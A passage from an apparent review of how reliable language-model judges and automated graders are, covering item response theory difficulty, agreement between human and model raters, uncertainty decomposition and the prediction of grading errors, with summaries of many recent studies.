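Residual hardness can also be high when raters agree. If all three had noticed the false claim and given a 2, the residual hardness for consistency would be 1.85, more than for the split ratings. This happens because the Rasch model gives each summary one quality for all four dimensions, so it expects a good summary to be good at everything. (In a real fit, the low ratings would also pull the quality estimate down somewhat.)

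### Quality matches better than hardness

Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. For residual hardness, the correlation was 0.145 across the 6,400 combinations of a summary and a dimension, so hardness for one panel accounts for only about 2% of the variance in hardness for the other. Averaging each summary's hardness over its four dimensions raised the correlation to 0.28.

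The weakest models and raters are at most part of the explanation. The table shows rank correlations for different panels. These correlations compare only the order of the summaries.

| Panels compared | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight people and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| The three experts and the same seven models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

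When the panels consisted of experts and larger models, they agreed fairly well about which summaries were good, but their hardness estimates were still almost unrelated. Leaving out raters whose scores fitted the Rasch model poorly didn't help, and fitting one Rasch model to everyone's ratings raised the correlation between the hardness estimates only from 0.145 to 0.17.

Noise could account for part of this weak correlation. Cong and colleagues report high reliability for the quality estimates (0.86 for people and 0.95 for models) but none for residual hardness, which is based on eight ratings from people, or three in the expert comparison. If its reliability were 0.4 for people and 0.8 for models, a perfectly measured correlation of 0.26 would shrink to the observed 0.145. A correlation of 0.26 would still be weak, but the gap between quality and hardness would be smaller.

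Residual hardness may also mean different things for the two panels. Cong and colleagues caution that it may reflect disagreement among raters, a poor fit of the Rasch model, or structure that the Rasch model leaves out. They compared it with a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more heavily. The rank correlations were between −0.83 and −0.87 for people, so their residual hardness mostly tracked disagreement, but only −0.37 to −0.62 for the language models. More of the language models' residual hardness may come from cases like the unanimous 2s, where the raters agree but their ratings differ from the Rasch model's prediction.

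### Checking facts and judging coherence

The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models depends heavily on the dimension. Cong and colleagues counted a summary as hard on a dimension if its residual hardness was above the panel's median.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
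| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Hard cases are defined by each panel's own median, so they make up half of all cases for people and half for models. The table shows where each panel's hard cases are concentrated, not which panel rates better. With only the experts and larger models included, the gap for consistency was slightly wider, at 26 percentage points.

Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for models because they have to check each claim against the article. They also suggest that coherence depends more on an overall impression, and that people may apply more varied standards to it. The explanation for consistency fits the results for extractive systems, which build summaries from sentences in the article. People found 39% of the ratings for these systems hard, compared with 54% for systems that write their own sentences. For the language models, 52% and 49% of these ratings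 were hard. A person can quickly see that a sentence was copied from the article, but this may not help a small model.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using interviews with mathematics teachers. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker meant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them. Claude's coherence scores came closest to people's overall ratings of the five models. Its scores for faithfulness and correctness often diverged from people's judgments of individual interpretations, especially when the meaning wasn't literal. But people rated only 60 interpretations, and five models are too few to establish which score works best.

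### Testing the judge instead of the text

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to test the judges themselves, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model:

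*P*(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the text's quality, which all four versions share. Each version has its own thresholds β_k and its own discrimination α, which sets how sharply its scores rise with quality. If a text's quality is 1 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, the chance of scoring at least 4 is 73% with a discrimination of 2 and 88% with a discrimination of 4.

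Choi and colleagues asked whether a judge's scores mean the same thing under every version of the prompt, and how much of the variation in estimated quality is real. They measured the second with marginal reliability, which is the variance of the quality estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty. If the variance is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.3, reliability is 0.75, just above the usual minimum of 0.7.

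On SummEval, all seven judges had a reliability of at least 0.81 for relevance, fluency and coherence. Four fell below 0.7 on consistency: Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.55), Qwen3-30B (0.60), Llama 4 Maverick (0.63) and Qwen3-235B (0.66). GPT-4o reached 0.91 and GPT-4o mini reached 0.88, but the meaning of GPT-4o mini's consistency scores changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt.

Some models much larger than those in Cong and colleagues' panel therefore also have trouble judging consistency. But low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are wrong. If a judge gives nearly every summary a 5 for consistency, its scores barely distinguish better summaries from worse ones, so reliability will be low even if most of the 5s are deserved.

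Choi and colleagues also compared the judges' quality estimates with human scores. For coherence on SummEval, every judge's estimates rose with the human scores, though at different rates. The researchers call this a calibration mismatch, which a developer may be able to reduce by rescaling the judges' scores. When judges rated the visual quality of edited images, their estimates sometimes leveled off or fell as human scores rose. The judges may have been assessing something different from what people assessed, a problem that rescaling can't fix.

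Models and people can rank responses similarly but still differ in how readily they apply a label. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to nine language models' ratings of 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The models' ranking of the comments by hatefulness correlated with the human ranking at 0.916, far higher than for the quality of summaries. But compared with human raters, the models needed a much more hateful comment before they would say that it dehumanized people, called for violence or supported genocide.

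### Predicting which cases are easy for people and hard for models

Cases that are easy for people and hard for models are the most useful to send to a person. In SummEval, 1,494 of the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, or 23.3%, fall into this group. If difficulty for people and difficulty for models were unrelated, the figure would be 25%.

Cong and colleagues tried to predict these cases with logistic regression. The inputs were the words of the article and summary, their lengths, the degree of compression, counts of sentences, digits and negations, and whether the system was extractive. The AUROC was 0.631 over all dimensions. Within single dimensions, it was 0.717 for relevance, 0.633 for consistency, 0.631 for fluency and 0.621 for coherence.

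The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the inputs don't include which dimension the raters were judging. The group contains 36% of the consistency cases but only 12% of the coherence cases. Ranking cases by dimension alone, with consistency first and coherence last, would give an AUROC of about 0.63. The result for relevance is better evidence that the text itself matters.

The predictions also got worse for new articles. Cong and colleagues measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that belong to the group, averaged over different cutoffs. Random flagging would score 0.233. The regression scored 0.341 when summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.289 when they couldn't.

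The most useful features differed between dimensions. For relevance, more heavily compressed summaries tended to be easy for people and hard for models to judge. For consistency, the most influential features included digits and negations, plausibly because they signal detailed claims that a rater has to check. These are associations, and several of the features are closely related, so adding digits to a summary wouldn't necessarily make it harder for a model to judge.

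### Texts that divide both people and models

The strongest evidence that models and people find the same texts hard comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers also labeled every text themselves, without discussing the cases. Each label was a yes or no, for example on whether a text contained negative campaigning.

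In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more, the models' average agreement with one of them was 0.89 when the other two had given the same label and 0.66 when they hadn't. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because when two careful people disagree about a text, a third person's label is hard for anyone to predict.

Disagreement among the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the human labels. Nakamura and colleagues measured it as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that said yes. The average was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. A 12–1 split among the models scores 0.14, and an 11–2 split scores 0.26.

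Other studies found similar results. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two model judges graded answers to riddles. When the judges disagreed on an answer, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions were less certain when three human annotators agreed less.

But models can also agree on the wrong verdict. The two riddle judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25–29% of the answers that people accepted as valid alternatives, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Models could similarly reject a correct answer from a student who describes evaporation in unusual words.

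The overlap is also weaker in some other tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation. A model judge's agreement with the most common label on a rating scale was 0.34 when only two people had chosen that label and 0.38 when three or four had. The corresponding human figures were 0.47 and 0.69. The paper nevertheless describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement.

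*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the spread of people's emotion labels for 2,000 Reddit comments with the spread of each model's repeated answers. The rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general-purpose models. A much smaller model trained on the same collection of labeled comments reached 0.47, so models can learn something about where people disagree. The general-purpose models did best on emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude, and worse on those that depend on context.

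Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks and concluded in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* that people and models struggled with the same categories, especially judgments of people's behavior. The models agreed with a trained linguist more on expressions of feeling than on those judgments. But agreement among the students who labeled the talks was similarly low in all three categories, between 0.19 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance, so no category was much harder for them than the others.

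Evidence about student answers is scarcer. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions. Agreement among human scorers on a question had no detectable effect on how well models scored it, and models did worst on some of the questions people found easiest to score. With only ten questions, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. It also compares whole questions, so it can't show whether people and models struggle with the same answers to a given question.

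One possible reason for the contrast with SummEval is that borderline texts split both people and models when the only options are yes and no. Cong and colleagues instead used a five-point scale and removed the effect of each summary's overall quality before comparing what was left. Their panel was also weaker than most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, and judging consistency required a second text. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

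### Difficulty depends on who is grading

These results suggest that a response's difficulty depends partly on the grader and on what the grader has to judge, although some texts divide almost everyone. The same summary can be easy to rate for coherence and hard to rate for consistency, and which of the two is harder can differ between people and models.

This limits what a teacher can learn from the difficulty scale for short answers. A teacher who watched the class leave dishes of salt water to dry would know what "By letting it sit in a dish for a day" means, while a model has only the words. To find out which responses are hard for teachers, a school would need several teachers to mark the same responses independently.

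Instructions can change the difficulty too. One task asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote its guidelines with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people on the same texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow.

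## Does response-based difficulty explain more than an uncertainty score?

In the discussion of their difficulty study, Cong and colleagues write that response-based difficulty offers "a more interpretable account of why particular answers are difficult to grade" than uncertainty estimates that come only from the model. Their argument has three steps, the last of them mostly implied:

1. An uncertainty score shows that a verdict is doubtful, but not what made it doubtful.
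2. Response features describe the student's answer, so they can show what in the answer causes trouble.
3. A teacher can act on that, for example by checking whether an unusual answer is right or by making the marking guide clearer.

Cong and colleagues didn't test this argument. They collected one label per response from each of 17 graders and computed no uncertainty estimate for any grader, so they couldn't compare difficulty with uncertainty.

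Other researchers accept the first step. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, say that most uncertainty scores don't tell users why an answer is uncertain in a way they can act on. A thesis on model explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), makes the same point about statements such as "I am 90% sure". Suppose a grader is 0.55 confident in its verdict on the cup response. The student may have been vague, the grader may have failed to connect "leave it overnight" with evaporation, or the marking scheme may not separate two labels clearly. These problems need different remedies, but the score is 0.55 in each case.

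The other steps depend on what "interpretable" means. An explanation can easily be readable without being faithful or useful. For example, any teacher can understand "This answer shares only two of the reference's six words." But that explanation is faithful only if the low overlap contributed to the grader's error, and it is useful only if it helps the teacher make better decisions, such as which verdicts to change.

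### A difficulty value is also just a number

If the cup response had a difficulty of 1.8, a teacher would know that nearly all of the panel misjudged it, but not why. A confidence of 0.55 would not show the reason either, so any explanation has to come from the features.

Five of the 12 features are simple counts, such as word overlap and length, which a teacher could check by hand. The other seven, such as semantic similarity and entailment, come from neural networks.

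Entailment, the feature most strongly related to difficulty, is one of those seven. A score of 0.2 means that a second model rated the answer as poorly supported by the reference, and a teacher may still ask why. The grader and the entailment model may also share a weakness. If neither matches "dried up" with "evaporated", the entailment score will be low when the grader makes its error, but it won't explain the error.

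The features also predict difficulty poorly for individual responses, so a tool that cited low entailment as the reason a response is hard would often cite it for responses that graders handle well. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that no single property explains difficulty and that their analysis can't establish causes. They suggest that several properties interact to make a response hard, but they didn't test for interactions.

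### Where does a feature end and a confidence score begin?

Cong and colleagues contrast their approach with confidence scores that come from the model. One of the works they cite, *Scoring with Confidence?* (2024), by Bexte, Horbach and colleagues, measures confidence in a score by the similarity between the student's response and an answer that someone has already scored. Cong and colleagues' own features include nearly the same measure, the response's similarity to the reference answer, but they treat it as a property of the response rather than as model confidence.

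A model-based estimate can also be fairly easy to interpret. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) change a prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as translating a passage into French and back, reordering its sentences, or removing words like "the". They then measure how much the model's answers vary under each change and use the results in a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is right. In their example, a model asked which country Normandy is in answers "Iceland" after a paraphrase and "Denmark" after a reordering, even though the passage says France.

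Each input to the regression has a visible weight, so a developer can see which kinds of change made the answer unstable and lowered the confidence score, though not which words in the passage were responsible. The score also partly reflects the response itself, because one input is computed from the response alone and measures whether one part contradicts another. This input needs several sentences, so it wouldn't work for most answers to the salt question. In some cases, the method beat earlier ones by more than 10% on AUROC.

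### Splitting uncertainty into sources

Some researchers have tried to separate a model's uncertainty by cause. Guo and colleagues have a model reword a question, clarify it if necessary, answer it and then check the answer. They repeat this many times and calculate a separate uncertainty estimate from each stage.

The evaluation measured how well each estimate picked out the questions that a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. The table shows each estimate's AUROC on tests of common sense (CommonsenseQA), school math (GSM8K) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), averaged over four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

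| Source of uncertainty | What the estimate measures | Common sense | Math | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | How far the rewordings differ from the original question | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguity | How far the clarifications change the meaning | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lack of knowledge | Entropy of the checked answers | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Slips while answering | How much the answers change after checking | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

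The excellent results for lack of knowledge are due in large part to the test's design. A model that spreads its answers over several options can't be right 70% of the time, so high-entropy questions will nearly always be among those it often gets wrong.

The test also shows only that the estimate predicts errors, not that missing knowledge caused them. Suppose a model is asked "Who won the World Cup final?" and answers for the 2018 men's final in half of its runs and the 2022 men's final in the other half. Its answers will be split evenly between "France" and "Argentina", giving an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though it can correctly name both winners when the year is specified. The ambiguity estimate should rise too, but the profile will still indicate a lack of knowledge. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not completely separate the sources of uncertainty. They think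 the ambiguity estimate did badly because the test questions were short and clear.

A better test uses cases where researchers know the true cause, as in Lail's experiment with three-sided dice. The two estimates in that experiment separated the judge's ignorance from the die's unpredictability fairly well. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the die's actual unpredictability. The estimate of unpredictability correlated at 0.45 with the die's actual unpredictability and at −0.12 with the judge's error. In contrast, the judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it knew nothing about a die and 0.4 when it knew only that the die was weighted, although its error was about the same.

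Lail then tried the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labeled whether the first sentence implied the second. The error for a pair was the total gap between the estimated and actual shares of people choosing each label. The aim was to choose the 10% of pairs for which another human label would reduce this error most. Choosing by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, so splitting the uncertainty added little to a rule that uses no model.

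Lail's method also uses the text being judged. One of its inputs is how similar each item is to items that people have already labeled, much like Cong and colleagues' isolation feature. This input could have shown whether unfamiliar text causes errors, but the judge was about equally reliable on all the sentence pairs, so there was little variation in reliability to explain.

### Asking whether the question or the model is at fault

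The source of uncertainty matters because different sources call for different actions. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a system should look up information or decline to answer if it lacks knowledge, but ask for clarification if the question is vague. A grader could similarly send a vague response back to the student and a technical one to a specialist.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell these situations apart. It gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some of which had no single right answer because they were ambiguous or lacked information. Each model could answer, say that the question was at fault, or say that the answer was beyond its own abilities. The last reply counted as correct only if the question was answerable and the model had failed to answer it correctly, so the correct choice depended on the model.

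The table shows F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it attributes a case to a given source) with recall (the share of that source's cases it finds). The first row is a calculated baseline for a model that always attributes the case to the question. Its recall is 100% because it finds every faulty question, and its precision is 50% because the scoring weights both groups equally.

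| Model | Knowledge: question at fault | Knowledge: model at fault | Reasoning: question at fault | Reasoning: model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the question | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
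| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

The scores for faulty questions are much less impressive when compared with the baseline. Ren and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B's 69.8% on knowledge questions as respectable, but it is only three points above the baseline, and the model scored 4.0% at recognizing its own limits. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on both. More accurate models weren't necessarily better at this task. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly but was well behind GPT-4o, an older model, in three of the four columns.

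Models confused missing information in a question with their own limitations, and also made the opposite mistake. One math problem omitted the amounts of chocolate that two workers made. Models often introduced symbols for these amounts, then attributed their failure to find them to their own limitations. Another question, which had a definite answer, asked which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a particular date. Models that couldn't answer it often called the question vague. A grading model could similarly be unfair to a student by reporting that their answer was unclear when the model itself lacked the relevant knowledge, such as that water evaporates from an open dish.

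Training can help models recognize their own limits. Ren and colleagues rewrote math problems to make them either too hard for the model or impossible to solve, and rewarded two small models for identifying why they couldn't solve them. On reasoning tasks, F1 for recognizing their own limits rose from 23.3% to 53.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 18.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3-8B, with no loss of accuracy. Both models also improved on knowledge questions, which weren't part of the training.

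These models were answering questions rather than grading. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat, 2026) applies a similar idea to content moderation, where a model judges people's posts. It combines token probabilities and entropy with indicators of why the model is uncertain, such as ambiguous content. Lail points out that these indicators are self-reported, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the answers in Ren and colleagues' test.

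### Pointing to the words behind the doubt

The most direct challenge to Cong and colleagues' argument comes from automated fact-checking, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. The task resembles comparing a student's response with a reference answer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that starts from an ordinary uncertainty score and then identifies the passages that might explain it.

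1. CLUE computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, to find pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that mattered to the verdict.
3. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The fact-checking model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of its uncertainty based on them.

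For the cup response, an explanation of this kind might be that "leave it overnight" could match "evaporated" but nothing in the response matches "leaving the salt". A teacher would learn more from that than from an overlap of one third.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were faithful. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and calculated the correlation between how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. For example, if adding "reportedly" to the evidence raised the entropy from 0.40 to 0.75, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

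Simply asking the models to explain their uncertainty gave correlations between −0.03 and −0.13 in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. With CLUE, the highest correlation was 0.102, which is an improvement but still means that the explanations mostly fail to reflect what changes the uncertainty.

People rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful and informative than the ordinary ones. But one of its two versions was more faithful and the other more plausible, so readers' opinions aren't a reliable guide to whether an explanation is faithful. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with marking criteria, requires a written reason for every verdict but warns that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations and can't replace human review. Models can easily produce readable explanations,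 and the same caution should apply to readable features of a response.

### What happens when researchers edit a response

Researchers can test whether a feature causes errors by changing it and grading the response again. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, using SciEntsBank with Qwen 2.5-72B as the grader. They used software to paraphrase students' answers, swap words for synonyms, and add typos or unimportant words.

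Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy or improved it slightly. This is evidence against the idea that unusual wording causes errors, because a paraphrase usually shares fewer words with the reference. Adding unimportant words reduced accuracy, although it can't lower the share of the reference's words that an answer contains. It can lower the overlap in word pairs by separating adjacent words. But the edits were automatic, so their effect on overlap probably varied a lot, and some verdicts could have improved while others got worse, leaving the average unchanged.

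Synonym substitutions did the most damage, but this is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion than it first seems, because Deng and colleagues found that some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar. In those cases the original human label no longer applied, and the grader may have been right to reject the edited answer.

The same study shows an error that starts with the grader. When Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with useless text such as the single word "Solution", the grader rejected more than 90% of the replacements. In some of the rest, it filled in a correct explanation from the reference answer and gave the student credit for it. A count of missing reference segments would flag such a response, but the error comes from what the grader added.

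In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) made a more controlled series of edits to 545 responses to questions about workplace and study situations, such as how two students could plan a project better. Their system uses GPT-5 models to extract features of each response and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. The scores are meant to reflect skills such as collaboration, not writing quality. Cohen's *d* is the average change in score divided by a standard deviation, and researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

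| Edit | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Restate the scenario (77% longer) | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Repeat the whole response | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Randomly alter 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Randomly alter 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

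Extra length had no effect by itself, which fits the near-zero correlation between length and difficulty that Cong and colleagues found. Scores depended mostly on content, and spelling didn't affect them until the text became almost unreadable. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. They studied only this system, so other graders could be more sensitive to these edits. They also measured changes in scores, not errors. Nobody re-marked the edited responses, so the right score may have changed too.

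A grader also has to react when an edit changes what the response deserves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write pairs of replies to medical questions, one meant to satisfy a marking criterion and the other to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If the replies did what they were meant to, the judge was wrong about at least one reply in each of the remaining pairs.

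Changing the criterion had even less effect. When the researchers reversed its meaning and left the reply alone, the judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for replies by one model and 32.2% for replies by another. A classifier given only the criteria also predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are easier to meet. Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten texts by hand, but acknowledge that unclear criteria and badly written replies may have contributed to the failures.

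Judges can miss changes in longer texts too. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reports how language models reviewed research papers whose contribution, soundness or presentation had been edited. The average overall rating fell by at most 0.07 on a 1–10 scale. Edits to a paper's soundness lowered its soundness score by less than 0.01 on a 1–4 scale.

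If what a response says barely affects a judge's output, the response's properties can't fully explain the judge's errors. A teacher who saw only those properties might look for a fault in the student's writing when the problem was the criterion or the judge. Stronger graders may be affected much more, as Walsh and Ivan's system was by off-topic responses.

The evidence shows only that Cong and colleagues' features are interpretable in the first sense. A teacher can read the simple counts easily and the neural scores with some explanation. Nobody has shown that the features are faithful to the causes of errors, and the paraphrasing result is some evidence that word overlap is not. The model-based methods are in a similar position. CLUE has at least been tested for faithfulness, but its score was low.

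### Editing one feature at a time

A direct test of faithfulness would start with responses that graders usually score correctly and change one feature at a time. These invented answers to the salt question show how. The reference answer has six distinct words: "the", "water", "was", "evaporated", "leaving" and "salt".

| Version | Words shared with the reference | Likely label | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
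| The water evaporated, leaving the salt. | 5 of 6 | correct | Nothing (starting point) |
| The water dried up and the salt stayed behind. | 3 of 6 | correct | Overlap |
| In our group's dish, the water evaporated, leaving the salt. | 5 of 6 | correct | Length |
| The salt evaporated, leaving the water. | 5 of 6 | contradictory | Meaning |

Several teachers would label every version without seeing the others, because even a careful rewording can change the mark an answer deserves. A panel of graders would then label all the versions, and the researchers would compare error rates within each set.

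Suppose a grader labels 400 pairs of answers in which only the overlap differs. If it gets 120 of the originals and 180 of the edited versions wrong, the edit has raised the error rate from 30% to 45%. That would be good evidence that low overlap causes errors for this grader. If the rate stayed at 30%, the correlation between overlap and difficulty would need another explanation, such as that incorrect answers tend to share fewer words with the reference. Counting the verdicts that changed in each direction would also be useful, because an increase of 60 errors could consist of 80 new errors and 20 corrected ones.

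Language models could help researchers write thousands of such versions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) presents a method for rewriting a student's text so that it deserves a chosen score, and compares this method with prompts that ask a model for the smallest possible edit. Changing only one feature is difficult. When Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini lower the reading level of their responses to third grade, the average length also fell from 54 words to 42. Researchers would need to recalculate all 12 features after each edit and discard versions in which the other features had changed too much.

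The same experiment could show how well an uncertainty score detects errors caused by the edits. If the grader's confidence fell whenever an edit caused an error, the score would detect the problem without identifying its cause. If confidence stayed at 0.95 while errors rose, the feature would provide information that the score lacked.

Testing usefulness requires having teachers review verdicts. Researchers could give four groups of teachers the same 200 verdicts and a fixed time to review them. One group would see only the verdicts, another would also see the grader's confidence, and a third would see a description of each response's features, such as "differs from the reference and resembles few other answers". The fourth would see descriptions taken from other responses. The researchers would count how many wrong verdicts each group corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. If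 the mismatched descriptions helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from making teachers look more carefully, not from explaining the error.

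## Which signal predicts grading errors better, and does combining them help?

Few studies have tested both kinds of signal on the same verdicts. In the most direct comparison so far, the text was a slightly better predictor than the model's uncertainty, but neither did much better than guessing. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) had two large open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, rate how difficult 10,004 English sentences are for language learners, on a six-level scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). Two experts had rated the same sentences, and Ehara tried to predict which of a model's ratings would differ from an expert's.

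One signal was the log-probability of the label that the model wrote, a form of token-probability confidence. The other was a geometric check that needs only the sentences and the model's labels:

1. A separate, much smaller model, such as ModernBERT, turns every sentence into an embedding *x*.
2. A program finds a direction *w* along which the sentences get harder, according to the labels. In the version that worked best, *w* runs between the average embeddings of the two most common labels. For GPT-OSS-120B, these were A2 (3,345 sentences) and B2 (3,230).
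3. The program calculates each sentence's position along that direction, *w* · *x*.
4. It compares each sentence with all those that have a different label. The gap is the position of the harder-labeled sentence minus that of the easier-labeled one, so it is negative if the two are in the wrong order.
5. It adds up each sentence's gaps. A low total suggests that the label doesn't fit the text.

Suppose three sentences labeled A2 are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and two labeled B2 are at 0.6 and 0.8. An A2 sentence's total is the sum of the differences found by subtracting its value from each B2 value. The A2 sentence at 0.1 gets 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The A2 sentence at 0.7 gets −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, the lowest total of the five, so a person should check it first.

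The table compares the two signals. The first number in each cell is for token probability and the second for the ModernBERT check.

| Model and expert | AUROC | PR-AUC | Real disagreements among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert A | 0.561, **0.606** | 0.579, **0.652** | 16, **20** |
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert B | **0.558**, 0.547 | 0.668, **0.690** | 19, **20** |
| Qwen3-235B, expert A | 0.567, **0.593** | 0.539, **0.591** | 11, **18** |
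| Qwen3-235B, expert B | **0.539**, 0.537 | 0.586, **0.610** | 17, 17 |

PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the list. Guessing would score the share of ratings that differ from the expert's, rather than 0.5. That share was probably between 0.5 and 0.65, judging by other scores in the study that ranked the sentences almost at random.

The ModernBERT check beats token probability on PR-AUC in all four comparisons but on AUROC in only two. It is the better choice for someone with time to recheck 20 ratings, but the two signals are about equally weak for sorting all 10,004. The choice of embedding model also matters. Ehara tried ten others, and all of them beat token probability on AUROC in the first comparison, but none did in the other three.

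The check is largely insensitive to a sentence's position in the middle of the scale. If there are equally many A2 and B2 sentences, typically at 0.2 and 0.8, a B1 sentence at 0.5 has gaps of 0.3 and 0.3, and one at 0.7 has gaps of 0.5 and 0.1. Both total 0.6, so the check doesn't distinguish them. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 2,899 sentences B1, 3,845 below B1 and 3,260 above it, so most of the effect of position would cancel out.

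Another version, which uses every level to find the direction, did worse than guessing in all four comparisons (AUROC 0.424 to 0.482). Ehara suggests that rarely used labels distorted the direction. Reversing that version's ranking would have beaten both signals in the table for expert B, so the totals may not always measure how well a label fits the text.

Ehara cautions that the method suits language difficulty because embeddings capture vocabulary and grammar, and that science subjects would need more than that. Marking science answers could be even harder, because "The salt evaporated, leaving the water" probably has almost the same embedding as the correct answer, "The water evaporated, leaving the salt." Ehara didn't test whether the two signals work better together.

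### Adding the labels of similar answers

Cong and colleagues combined the two kinds of signal in their confidence study. Their grader, gpt-oss-20b, marked SciEntsBank responses as correct or incorrect, and 70.4% of its verdicts matched the human labels. They used 10% of the 4,562 responses to build a combined score and the other 90% to test it.

The new ingredient was cluster entropy, which measures how mixed the human labels are among similar answers. A program groups the responses from the 10% into clusters with similar embeddings. If *p* is the share of a cluster's responses with a given label, its entropy is

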